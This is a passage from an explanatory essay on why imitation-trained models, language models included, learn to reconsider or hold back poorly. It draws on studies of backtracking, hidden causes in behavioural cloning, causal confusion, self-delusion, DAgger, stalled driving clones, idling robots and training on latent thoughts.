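Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for second thoughts directly. They chose four behaviours that help people solve problems:

- Verification is checking a result along the way.
- Backtracking is explicitly dropping an approach that isn't working.
- Subgoal setting is breaking a problem into manageable steps.
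- Backward chaining is starting from the desired result and working out what would lead to it.

Verification and backtracking both count as second thoughts, since they check or change an earlier step.

Gandhi and colleagues sampled 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web text for training models. They used a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, to count instances of each behaviour in each document, giving it examples as a guide. Even in these collections, verification and backtracking were infrequent.

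The result is informative because mathematical text should be a good place to find written reasoning. However, the count is an average per document, and many mathematical documents, such as lists of definitions, give the writer nothing to backtrack from. Calculating how often writers record their changes of course would also require knowing how often they changed course. The players who thought aloud during the Game of 24 took many wrong turns that their final equations didn't show, and mathematicians presumably take wrong turns that their published proofs don't show. A low recording rate is therefore plausible, but the documents alone can't establish it.

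### Adding second thoughts to the training text

Gandhi and colleagues wanted to explain why two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, responded so differently to the same training. They applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained models, using Countdown, a game like the Game of 24 but with a changing target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer none, with a small bonus for using the right format.

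Both models started out poor at the game. By the end of training, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. Qwen began to improve around step 30 of 250, as its responses grew much longer and it verified and backtracked more. Llama did little of either throughout. Qwen had also used all four behaviours more often before reinforcement learning began. A much larger Llama model generally used them more than the small one but still rarely backtracked.

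Later in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". It tried one combination after another until it found one that worked. It was still checking its attempts in some sense, but the checking went unwritten, as human deliberation can, so a count of written verifications would have missed it.

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so their scores alone don't show that these behaviours caused the improvement. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to Countdown problems in prescribed styles. In one set, it could backtrack but had to avoid the other three behaviours. Other sets combined backtracking with one more behaviour or used all four. The researchers fine-tuned the small models on 1,000 examples from a set and then repeated the reinforcement learning.

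After training on examples that included backtracking, Llama improved enough to match Qwen. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. The training evidently kept the behaviours that were useful for Countdown, and training on a different task might have kept a different mixture.

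Llama might have improved only because it had learned to write more before answering. Gandhi and colleagues tested this with examples that left the reasoning empty and others that filled it with meaningless placeholders, matched in length to the real reasoning. With either set, Llama's final score stayed at about 30% to 35%. Training on empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had used before. This is close to the original worry about unwritten deliberation, because the model was trained on examples that left out the thinking and lost some of its habit of reconsidering.

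Another set contained only solutions that included the four behaviours but reached the wrong answer. Llama did just as well after training on these as after training on correct solutions, so it had needed examples of searching for an answer, even failed ones.

All these examples came from Countdown. To see whether more general text would work, Gandhi and colleagues sorted OpenWebMath documents into those that showed the behaviours and those that showed hardly any. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite both groups as questions, thoughts and answers, producing two collections of 8.3 million tokens each. They then continued Llama's pretraining on one collection or the other before starting reinforcement learning on Countdown. Llama performed about as well as Qwen when the collection was rich in the behaviours, but improved only a little with the other.

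The two collections differed in more than their source documents. The rewriting model was instructed to include the target behaviours in the enriched collection and had no such instruction for the other. It also put the thoughts into the first person, and may have added some of the second thoughts itself. The experiment therefore shows that Llama benefited from text in which somebody visibly reconsiders, but not that the original web pages would have been enough.

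For mathematics, this is strong evidence that a shortage of written second thoughts can limit a model's performance. It also suggests how this happens. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally, so a model that never backtracks is never rewarded for backtracking. Gandhi and colleagues expect the principle to hold in other areas, but they did not test it in coding or creative writing, for example.

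Their experiments bear even less directly on restraint. A Countdown player who backtracks is still trying to finish the puzzle, and none of the four behaviours involves stopping, asking for help or leaving something alone. A model that admitted it couldn't find a solution would have received no more reward than one that gave a wrong answer, so training didn't encourage such admissions. The researchers list recognising what one already knows as a behaviour for others to study, which is probably closer to what a model needs in order to abstain. More backtracking could make a model less restrained in some settings if it responds to every obstacle by looking for another way round it.

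### Counting decisions to hold back

Neither Gandhi and colleagues nor Gordon and Van Durme counted decisions not to act. Comparing counts of "decided not to" and "decided to" would probably exaggerate how often writers report restraint relative to action, because people reporting an ordinary act seldom mention the decision. They write "I went to the shop", not "I decided to go to the shop". Someone reporting that they stayed at home has more reason to mention that they had thought about going.

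A phrase search also finds things that aren't restraint. A company that "decided not to renew" a contract may just have found a cheaper supplier. Kamath and colleagues had this problem with their captions. Only about one in eight of those containing a negation term used it in the relevant way. Any count of restraint would need a similar check by hand, by readers who have enough of the story to tell whether the writer could have acted and had wanted to.

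Other traces of caution are also hard to interpret. "I don't know" can be an honest answer, a verbal tic or a line from a song. Hedges such as "may" and "perhaps" are common in academic writing, partly by convention, and a writer can add one without having reconsidered anything.

View counts on a question-and-answer site are a starting point for estimating how many people could have said "I don't know" and didn't. If a question has 5,000 views and three people replied, at most 4,997 people held back. Most of them probably never intended to answer, and some may have viewed the question several times, so the true number could be far smaller.

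Software projects keep more complete records. When programmers save a change, known as a commit, they attach a message that describes it and sometimes gives their reasons. One could count how many messages explain the change rather than only describe it. But commits record only changes. If a programmer looks at an ugly piece of code, realises that three other programs rely on it and leaves it alone, they make no commit.

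In speech, people often correct themselves as they go, as in "the meeting's on Tuesday, no, Wednesday". A writer usually fixes the same mistake, so the reader sees only "Wednesday". Comparing recorded conversation with edited prose would show how many of these corrections editing removes, provided the transcriber kept them. According to Schneier on Security, the speech in some training data comes from films and television, where writers scripted it. An actor may say "no, Wednesday" because a scriptwriter wanted the character to sound flustered.

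### What data filters might remove

Whether cleaning a text collection removes hesitation depends on the filter. A filter that favours careful prose might keep it, but a forum reply that begins "um, not sure about this, but" could get a low quality score, even if the doubt is its most useful part.

An older example shows how much a cleaning rule can change the proportions. Gordon and Van Durme also used Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text and discards incomplete ones, such as statements about murder that name no victim. In the raw web text, "murdered" was about four times as common as "breathed", but among the claims that Knext kept, breathing was more than twice as common as murder. This change happened to bring the proportions closer to reality, but Knext also produced 31,168 claims that a person may be late and only 14 that a person may be on time. Knext worked from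 a different collection of texts, so the filter accounts for only part of these changes.

Gandhi and colleagues deliberately made one of their two OpenWebMath collections poor in second thoughts, using a classifier to select the documents. The model trained on that collection gained little from reinforcement learning. Developers are unlikely to remove backtracking on purpose, but a quality filter that happened to favour polished solutions over messy working could have a similar, milder effect.

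Researchers could check this by running a classifier like Gandhi and colleagues' on documents before and after cleaning, for instance on the published Olmo 3 data. They would need to count rewritten documents as well as deleted ones, since a Reddit discussion turned into multiple-choice questions may lose all its second thoughts.

### Where people do write their deliberation down

Plenty of deliberation does get into text. In the third act of *Hamlet*, the prince finds his uncle alone at prayer, has an easy chance to kill him, and decides not to, explaining his reasoning in full. He fears that a man who dies praying might go to heaven. This isn't the kind of caution developers have in mind, but it is still a written account of someone deciding not to act, and novels contain many more. Diarists also record things they nearly did, although most diaries are never published.

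People on advice forums write at length about whether to leave a job or confront a friend, and strangers argue over what they should do. Many of the people who ask never come back to say what they decided, so the forum records the deliberation but not the choice, the reverse of most other records.

Some institutions write down a proposal before anyone decides on it, so the record shows the opportunity to act even when nobody takes it. Wikipedia keeps discussions in which editors propose deleting an article and others persuade them to leave it alone. Mailing lists for software projects preserve changes that the maintainers rejected, often with the reasons. Judges who conclude that they have no power to hear a case usually explain why in a written opinion, but the US Supreme Court turns away most petitions without giving a reason. Researchers could use such archives to count both the proposals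 and the refusals, which is rarely possible for decisions in private life.

Archives like these are plentiful, but they come from particular people and occasions. Schneier on Security notes that online quarrels leave a permanent record while the spoken conversations in which people reconcile do not. It also shows how one writer can distort the picture of a whole society. Cicero wrote about 10% of all surviving Latin, and his works contain 70% of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". A few thousand Wikipedia editors who enjoy arguing about procedure could similarly skew what a model learns about changing one's mind.

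Quantity might make up for some of this. If only one token in a million came from text with second thoughts, Olmo 3's pretraining data would still contain about 70% as much of that text as the whole collection that helped Llama. But Llama was trained on that collection all together, in a consistent format, with reinforcement learning straight afterwards. Its original pretraining data presumably also contained many scattered examples of backtracking, yet Llama seldom backtracked after that pretraining alone.

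The proportion of relevant examples seems to matter as well as the number. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned a model that describes images on two sets of about 26,000 examples. Counting objects was involved in 7% of the examples in one set and 39% in the other. The model scored 50.7% on a counting test after training on the first set and 54.4% after training on the second. The gain was modest, and counting objects is very different from restraint. Still, a developer who wants a model to reconsider would probably do better to gather passages that show reconsideration than to rely on those scattered among trillions of tokens.

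## What happens when an imitator sees the choice but not the reason

A model trained on more passages in which people hold back might still learn to hold back at the wrong times. Knowing when to hold back depends on knowing why people did, and the record often leaves out the reason.

### Averaging over a hidden cause

Suppose an expert chooses an action $a$ on the basis of $o$, which the learner can also observe, and $z$, a hidden cause. Let $\pi_E(a \mid o, z)$ be the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in that situation. The recordings contain only $o$ and $a$. With unlimited data, the best prediction that behavioural cloning can make is how often the expert took each action in situations that looked like $o$:

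$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid o) = \sum_z P(z \mid o)\, \pi_E(a \mid o, z)$$

The clone's policy is therefore the expert's policy averaged over the hidden cause, with each value of $z$ weighted by its probability given $o$. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) derives an average of this kind and describes an equivalent procedure. The procedure is to pick a value of $z$ at random according to its probability, then do what the expert would do if that value were the true one, so the clone in effect acts on a made-up reason.

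In a hypothetical factory, a machine stops now and then, and an operator restarts it unless a warning lamp is lit. The lamp is lit in 20% of stoppages. A camera films the machine and the operator's hands but not the lamp, and a clone learns from the footage. The clone can either sample its actions at random, using the probabilities it has learned, or always take the likelier action. The table shows how many times each would restart the machine in 100 stoppages.

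| | Lamp lit (20 stoppages) | Lamp off (80 stoppages) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0 | 80 |
| Clone that samples | 16 | 64 |
| Clone that takes the likelier action | 20 | 80 |

The operator and the sampling clone both refrain 20 times in 100, so counting refusals alone would show no difference between them. But the clone refrains at random, so it restarts the machine in 80% of the dangerous cases and leaves it idle in 16 cases where a restart would have been safe. The other clone never refrains, because restarting is always the more likely action.

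More footage of the same kind doesn't help. The clone might estimate the refusal rate at 21% after a thousand stoppages and 20.0% after a million, but nothing in the film indicates which stoppages happened with the lamp lit.

Training also penalizes the clone for refusing more often to allow for the lamp it can't see. If training scores each prediction by its logarithm, as in next-word prediction, a clone that matches the operator's 20% refusal rate averages about −0.50 per stoppage, while one that gives refusal a probability of 50% averages −0.69, which is worse. Yet the extra caution might be wise. Suppose a restart with the lamp lit does 100 times as much harm as leaving a safe machine idle. Over 100 stoppages, a clone that refuses at random 20% of the time would do an average of 1,616 units of harm, while one that never restarted the machine would do 80. A sensible person who couldn't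 see the lamp would probably leave the machine alone and ask somebody. The operator never demonstrated that, having always been able to see the lamp.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, restated by Rohatgi and colleagues, that a good enough imitator does about as well as its data. The clone's footage would look just like the operator's, so the clone does equally well on any measure that depends only on what the camera shows, but the harm depends on the lamp, which the camera doesn't show.

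The learner does better if it can observe something related to the hidden cause. Suppose the camera also shows a colleague, who steps back from the machine 90% of the time when the lamp is lit and 10% of the time when it isn't. By the same formula, the clone would refrain in 69% of cases when the colleague steps back and 3% when she doesn't. It would then restart the machine in 37% of the dangerous cases rather than 80%. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to become negligible where observations reveal nearly everything the expert was acting on. At the other extreme, *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) concludes that imitation is impossible in its example of a driver whose speed depends on a speed limit the imitator cannot observe.

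For a language model, then, a lot depends on how much of a writer's reason the surrounding text reveals. A reader can infer much of the reason from a letter that turns down a job "given what your auditors found", but almost none of it from a thread in which somebody doesn't reply.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Extra information can also mislead a learner. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two models trained to imitate the same human driver. One gets a camera image of the road and the dashboard, and the other gets the same image with the dashboard masked. Both learn to predict the driver's braking well, but the model with the full image drives badly when put on the road. It has learned to brake when a dashboard light is on, and that light comes on when the driver brakes. Because the light is an effect of braking, it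 can't prompt the model to start braking.

The learner can observe the real cause here, since the pedestrian is in the picture, but the light is an easier clue. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) connects this case with cases where the cause is hidden by treating the hazard as a common cause of the braking and the light. In the recordings, the braking and the light occur together. Once the clone is driving, its own behaviour determines whether the light is on, so the light no longer indicates a hazard.

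De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the expert's previous action to a clone's input. In Atari games, they printed it on the screen as a small number. In Pong, the clone given this number predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it hadn't trained on, but scored fewer points when it played. Clones given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them.

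They also cite a driving experiment by other researchers in a realistic video game, which compared clones with and without a record of the car's recent path. The clone with the record predicted the human driver better but averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4 for the clone without it. The averages varied a lot, but the pattern is awkward for developers because the easiest measure, accuracy on held-out recordings, favoured the clone that collided more.

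None of these experiments involved text, but a language model could plausibly make a similar mistake. People who doubt a claim tend to hedge several sentences in a row because the evidence remains weak throughout. A model might learn only that hedges follow hedges. It would then match the caution or confidence of its prompt, regardless of the evidence.

A researcher could test whether the brake light affects a driver's braking by switching it on by hand and watching whether the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues propose a similar method. They train a single network that can act on any combination of inputs, which gives $2^n$ candidate policies for $n$ inputs. To choose among them, they either ask the expert what to do in situations where the candidates disagree most, or run the candidates and measure how well each performs. Asking the expert isn't possible with old text, since most of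 its writers are no longer around to answer.

Robotics researchers still run into this problem. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) let an operator take over from a robot whenever it was about to go wrong, and trained a small add-on to correct the robot's main model. The add-on learns the difference between the operator's movement and the main model's output. If the main model's output was to move 5 millimetres left and the operator moved 3 millimetres left, the correction is 2 millimetres to the right.

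Guo and colleagues prove that an add-on given the main model's intended movement faces exactly the same problem as one that has to learn the operator's whole action from scratch. The intended movement is an explicit number, while the operator's reason, perhaps a peg that is about to go in off-centre, has to be inferred from the camera images. The add-on can cancel out the intended movement and so gains nothing from it, and no amount of data changes this. Guo and colleagues therefore withheld the number. With two hours of human data, the success rate on a real task, inserting a plug into a socket, rose from 10% to 53%.

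That remedy applies only to this kind of add-on. Guo and colleagues note that each earlier case needed its own fix, and that one earlier paper rejected causal confusion as the cause. That paper attributed the failure to feedback, in which a clone's own actions carry it into situations unlike those in its training data. Guo and colleagues describe these failures, whether called causal confusion or feedback, as "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

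### Treating its own actions as evidence

The main argument in *Shaking the foundations* is about what happens after an imitator acts. Ortega and colleagues describe two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that the box the expert opens always contains the prize.

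Now the model has to choose a box itself, without being told anything. The best it can do is pick one at random. But if it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it would treat the expert's, it will be certain that it will get the prize, although the real chance is one in two. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. To avoid it, the model has to treat its choice as an intervention, which gives no evidence about where the prize is, and learn only from what it finds in the box.

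They simulated a longer version with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An onlooker who sees the expert pick an arm should multiply by six (0.6 divided by 0.1) the odds that it is the best arm. If the arm then doesn't pay, the onlooker should divide those odds by three (0.75 divided by 0.25). A model that treats its own picks like the expert's therefore doubles the odds it gives an arm of being the best every time it picks that arm and loses.

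In one simulated run, such a model chose the third arm in 19 of 20 rounds, although that arm paid out only five times and the first arm was the best. In two of the three runs of this kind, the model mostly stuck to a poor arm. In three other runs, the model did not treat its own picks as evidence, tried more of the arms, and ended up mostly choosing the best one.

Self-delusion would also make the factory clone more dangerous. In the footage, the operator restarts the machine only when the lamp is off. If the clone restarts it by chance with the lamp lit, and then treats the restart as if the operator had made it, it will infer that the lamp is off and run the machine at full speed, as the operator would on a safe day.

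Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to language models, for which the hidden cause might be a writer's intention, mood or private knowledge. In their opening example, an imagined fast-food chatbot keeps saying that cheeseburgers are on the menu, even as the customer corrects it, because it treats its own earlier statements as evidence about the menu. The same could happen with confidence. Once a model has written a firm opening sentence, the text looks like it was written by someone who knew the answer, and such people usually go on to give details. A person who was bluffing would at least know it and could still back out.

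The effect is small when the user's words make the hidden facts plain, and can be large when the words are ambiguous. It could also build up over time if a model is retrained on a web full of its own output, because its earlier mistaken inferences would become training data.

Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model choose an action, asking an expert who knows the hidden cause what they would have done at that point, and training the model on the expert's answer. This requires an available expert, because once the model chooses differently from the expert in a recording, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Even recordings of every possible sequence of events wouldn't solve this, because the hidden cause influenced which sequences the experts produced. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem that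 would require assumptions about the hidden cause.

Reinforcement learning, which is not imitation, gives chatbots some feedback on their own words. This feedback may well reduce self-delusion on tasks with a reliable score, such as mathematics problems.

### Writers who know things the model doesn't

A biographer who writes that a minor painter was born in 1874 has probably looked up the date, but the text doesn't show the search. Biographers who couldn't find the date may have left it out without comment, so what a writer knew is a hidden cause of what appears in the text.

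If the painter appeared only once or twice in a model's training data, the model may spread its probability over dozens of years. It has learned to copy biographies, which state dates without hedging, so it will probably state whichever year it samples in the same way, even though it ought to abstain.

Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't necessarily help, because they reflect what the writers didn't know. A model can correctly copy a physicist's statement that nobody knows what dark matter is, but no writer could have described the model's own ignorance about the painter.

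*Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) applies this reasoning to small models fine-tuned on answers from larger ones. If an example contains an answer the small model never learned, the model may learn to guess on similar questions. If the example answer is "I don't know" but the small model has learned the real answer, the training teaches it to withhold information. Whether an example makes a model more or less honest could therefore depend on what that model already knows.

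Some evidence fits the hypothesis. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), experiments by Gekhman and colleagues in 2024 suggested that models learn fine-tuning examples more slowly when they contain new facts. Once learned, these facts may make a model more likely to hallucinate, or state falsehoods, about things it learned earlier. The same paper mentions a proof by Kalai and Vempala that, for certain kinds of fact, even a model with well-calibrated probabilities must hallucinate at some minimum rate.

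Models are somewhat sensitive to the limits of their knowledge. *HalluHard* (2026) compares questions about obscure artworks and research papers with questions about ones that don't exist. Models abstained more often on the invented items and gave wrong answers more often on the obscure ones. Perhaps an obscure real title is familiar enough for a model to start answering, while an invented one isn't.

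Developers can try to match the training examples to what the model knows. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to abstain on questions where it had little confidence in its own answer. Across six models, the results were indistinguishable from those of a method that used the correct answers to decide when the model should abstain, and both methods greatly reduced hallucination. Confidence is a useful stand-in for knowledge, but the models gave confident wrong answers to 36% of all the questions, and the method kept those answers as training examples even though these were the cases where a second thought would be most valuable.

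### Mistakes that experts don't show how to fix

Good drivers seldom drift off the road, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to get back on. If a model trained to imitate them drifts slightly, it will be in a situation that its training data barely covers, and it is likely to make a worse mistake.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how fast these mistakes can accumulate. Suppose a clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ in situations the expert encountered, and has to act for $T$ steps. If it met only such situations, it would make about $T\epsilon$ mistakes. But its first mistake may take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it could err at every remaining step, so the total can reach $T^2\epsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to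 10 mistakes rather than 0.1. This is a worst case, and a clone driving on a wide, empty road would do better.

Finished text may have the same gap for a different reason. Writers usually delete both their mistakes and any trace of recovering from them, as in the keystroke logs of scientific abstracts, so a model trained on finished text gets few examples of a writer noticing that an earlier paragraph was wrong.

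The method that Ross and colleagues propose, called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), gets experts to demonstrate recovery:

1. Train a clone on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the clone act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new clone on everything collected so far, and repeat from step 2.

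Early clones can get into situations too hopeless to yield anything useful, so the expert may take some of the turns at first. According to *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018), DAgger's main advantage is that the expert teaches the learner to recover from past mistakes. If an expert could recover from any single mistake within a few steps, the bound on the clone's mistakes grows roughly in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

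DAgger takes a lot of the expert's time, although some later methods consult the expert only when the learner's predictions are uncertain. It can also be dangerous, because a half-trained clone might put a human driver into near-collisions.

DAgger doesn't reveal a hidden cause either. Even if the factory operator commented on every stoppage the clone encountered, the operator would still say "leave it" in 20% of cases that all look the same to the clone. In tasks with many steps, the expert's comments can at least prevent self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues' remedy resembles DAgger in this respect, but they point out that a clone that could predict the expert perfectly would gain little from DAgger if there were no hidden cause, whereas with a hidden cause, learning from recordings alone leaves a bias regardless of the size of the model or the amount of data.

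### Cars that stay stopped

Driving logs, game recordings and robot demonstrations do record inaction, so they show what an imitator might learn if restraint left a trace.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes clones trained in a driving simulator to imitate a program that had the exact positions of all vehicles and pedestrians. The program slowed down for a pedestrian within 15 metres and stopped for one within five. The clones had only a camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left at the next junction".

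Some driving models trained by imitation stopped and never started again. In the recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so a model can predict very well by learning that stopped cars stay stopped. Researchers call this the inertia problem. A model that stays stopped at a green light has learned to stop without learning why the recorded drivers stopped.

Codevilla and colleagues compared clones trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The share of test drives that failed through inertia rose with the amount of training data, and ten hours gave the best results in most conditions. They explain that most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so extra hours add many more examples of those and relatively few unusual situations.

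They reduced the problem by having the network also predict the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to use visual cues such as traffic lights and free space. This raised success rates substantially, but some cars still failed to start moving.

Chance also played a part. Two clones trained with the same data and settings but different random numbers developed different faults. One was more likely to rear-end other cars, and the other often stopped when there was no threat. The amount of stopping in the data therefore doesn't alone determine how cautious a clone will be.

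*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) warns that making the car accelerate more readily, an easy cure for inertia, could cause collisions. The paper proposes a model that first identifies which inputs caused the driver's actions and then relies on those. In simulation, it reduced inertia by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% compared with earlier methods. The drop in both is better evidence of learned caution than a drop in inertia alone, because a car that merely stopped less would probably have crashed more.

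### Deleting the moments when nothing happens

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained a model to imitate Minecraft players using about 70,000 hours of online video. A separate model inferred from the footage which keys the players had pressed. The players took the null action, with no key press or mouse movement, 35% of the time. They might have been waiting for something in the game to finish, pausing between actions, or fetching a glass of water.

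Early clones took the null action far more often, in many cases over 95% of the time. Averaging over hidden causes would explain a clone that took it 35% of the time but at the wrong moments, but it doesn't explain a rate above 95%.

A likely explanation is that small errors build up, as they do for stopped cars. In an invented example, a player who is idle in one frame of video has a 98% chance of being idle in the next, and players start idling often enough to spend 35% of their time idle. A clone that puts that chance at 99.9% but gets everything else right will idle about 92% of the time. The screen hardly changes during a pause and doesn't show that the player has come back with the water, so the clone has little evidence of when to start again.

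Baker and colleagues dealt with this by deleting every frame with a null action from the data used to train their largest models. Later tests suggested that deleting only runs of three or more null frames worked slightly better. At 20 frames a second, those are pauses of at least 0.15 seconds. Filtering generally helped the clones craft more items.

Removing inaction from the training data didn't always remove it from the clone's behaviour. One version, which determined separately whether to press each key, still produced many null actions after training on data that contained none. These occurred when the outputs for all the keys happened to be "don't press" at once, so there was no reason behind the inaction in either the player or the clone.

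In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) built a similar clone for Crafter, a simpler two-dimensional game, and chose nearly the opposite filter. About half the actions in their recordings were null actions, which do nothing. They deleted runs of null actions shorter than 20 steps and kept the longer ones, because a long wait might be strategic, as when a player shelters from monsters. They also deleted everything recorded during sleep. Null actions fell to 3% of the data, and the clone improved.

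The demonstrators in Crafter were trained programs, not people, so none of them paused to fetch water. A step in Crafter also covers much more than a frame of Minecraft, since a player can make a pickaxe in one step. Even so, both filters rely on the length of a wait because the recordings don't show the reason for it. A Minecraft player who stands still for ten seconds to let a monster pass leaves the same null actions as one who is reading a text message, and VPT's filters delete both.

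### Robots that pause

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested four kinds of imitation learner on a cheap robot arm. The arm had to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket while ignoring two red balls. A person gave the demonstrations by remote control, and the arm typically did not move for the first 2.8 seconds.

One of the learners, Diffusion Policy, never started moving in 106 of 110 attempts. Cowling then trimmed the idle opening from every demonstration and trained it again. After that, it failed to start in 15 of 150 attempts, nine of which involved models trained on 12 demonstrations. Successful deliveries rose from 3 in 110 attempts to 49 in 150. The simplest explanation is that Diffusion Policy had learned to stay still in the starting position.

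The tests before and after trimming took place on different days, but a change in the equipment is unlikely to explain the difference in results. An untrimmed model that Cowling retrained and tested alongside the trimmed ones still failed to start in 9 of 10 attempts. Two other untrimmed models, retrained with a slightly different procedure, failed in only 8 of 20, which suggests that idle openings don't always have such a strong effect.

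Results from the other learners, all trained on the untrimmed demonstrations, support this. SmolVLA never started in 94 of 200 attempts, while ACT and π0.5 started in all 610 of theirs. Cowling considered whether freezing depends on how far ahead each learner plans. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA plan about 1.6 seconds ahead, so from the starting position their whole plan is usually to stay still. ACT plans 3.3 seconds ahead, which includes the first movement. But π0.5 plans no further ahead than SmolVLA and never froze, so planning distance doesn't fully explain the freezing.

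A delay at the start of a demonstration is probably safe to delete, but pauses in the middle may matter more. Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* that successful demonstrations often contain a brief pause just before a difficult step, such as grasping a glass or inserting a plug. These pauses are about as close as a robot's log comes to recording deliberation. Models trained to imitate these demonstrations copied the pauses but often got stuck in them. In simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, 84.9% of one such model's failed attempts included idling.

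Filtering out the smallest movements and making the clone commit to longer sequences of actions cut that figure to 3.5%, but this often lowered the overall success rate, even after extensive tuning. Chen and colleagues suggest that small movements tend to occur where a task needs precision, so the filter was also removing examples of careful work.

Idling doesn't always come from the demonstrations. On a real task with a three-fingered hand, 90% of failures included idling, although the demonstrations came from a trained program and contained no pauses. The imitator had learned in simulation and seems to have got stuck when the real world looked different from the simulation.

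Chen and colleagues used the pauses instead of removing them. When their system detected that the robot was idling, it nudged the arm back towards its starting position and let the clone try the difficult step again. This raised success rates by an average of 4.4 percentage points in simulation and by 15 to 35 points on the real task, with 20 trials per method. The robot still had no way to work out what the person had been checking during the pause.

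## Inferring unstated thoughts and limits from what people left behind

A recording of a pause doesn't show what the person was checking, but an observer may be able to guess. Similarly, a reader who sees that a rude email got the reply "Let's talk about this on Monday" may suspect that whoever replied was too angry to say more. Some researchers have language models write out such guesses and then train the models on them. Others look at what people could have done but never did, and try to infer the rules those people were following.

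### Training on guessed thoughts

Ruan and colleagues treat the thinking behind a text as an unobserved variable, which they call a latent thought. If $X$ is the text and $Z$ is the thought, an ordinary language model learns $p(X)$, the probability that somebody would write the text. A latent-thought model learns

$$p(Z, X) = p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)$$

which is the probability that somebody would have the thought and then write the text. The same model also learns to work backwards, producing $q(Z \mid X)$, an estimate of how likely each thought is given the text.

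Web pages don't usually include the thoughts behind them, so in the main experiment Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to guess those thoughts. They split mathematical web pages into passages of about eight sentences and asked the model for the background knowledge missing from each passage and the reasoning behind each claim. One page has an instruction to shift the data so that the average is zero before starting an analysis. The model's guess at the reasoning was that, without this step, the analysis would not separate where the data lie from how spread out they are.

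Each thought appeared either before or after its passage in the training text, chosen at random with equal probability. Thought-first examples trained the model to produce a thought and then the text that follows from it, while passage-first examples trained it to guess the thought from the passage. Both tasks are next-token prediction, so the training procedure needed little change.

Ruan and colleagues tested this on TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion weights. They continued its pretraining on 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages for a total of 8 billion tokens, so training repeated the same material several times. The table gives its scores on MATH, which contains competition problems, and GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems.

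| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of pages, no repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning written in | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The original pages with latent thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Adding thoughts helped more than supplying nearly 17 times as much original text. Some of the gain probably came from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge of mathematics, since it is a much stronger model than TinyLlama. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, which helped less. The MATH score fell to 22.4% when Ruan and colleagues mixed the thoughts with unrelated passages, so keeping each thought with the text it explained seems to have mattered too.

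### Letting a model improve its own guesses

A model that depends on GPT-4o-mini for its thoughts may never get much better than GPT-4o-mini at producing them. Ruan and colleagues therefore tried a loop in which a model mostly supplies its own:

1. Train the model on a small collection of pages with thoughts by GPT-4o-mini.
2. Have it write four candidate thoughts for each passage in a larger collection.
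3. Give each candidate a weight, and choose one at random in proportion to the weights.
4. Retrain the original model on the larger collection with the chosen thoughts, then use the result to repeat from step 2.

The weight is

$$w = \frac{p(Z, X)}{q(Z \mid X)}$$

It is high for a thought that is plausible in itself and makes the text likely. Dividing by $q$ stops the model from favouring a thought merely because it guesses that thought often.

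In an invented example, a model proposes two thoughts behind the email that says "Let's talk about this on Monday".

| Thought | $p(Z)$ | $p(X \mid Z)$ | $q(Z \mid X)$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy until Monday" | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| "I'm too angry to answer now" | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.002 |

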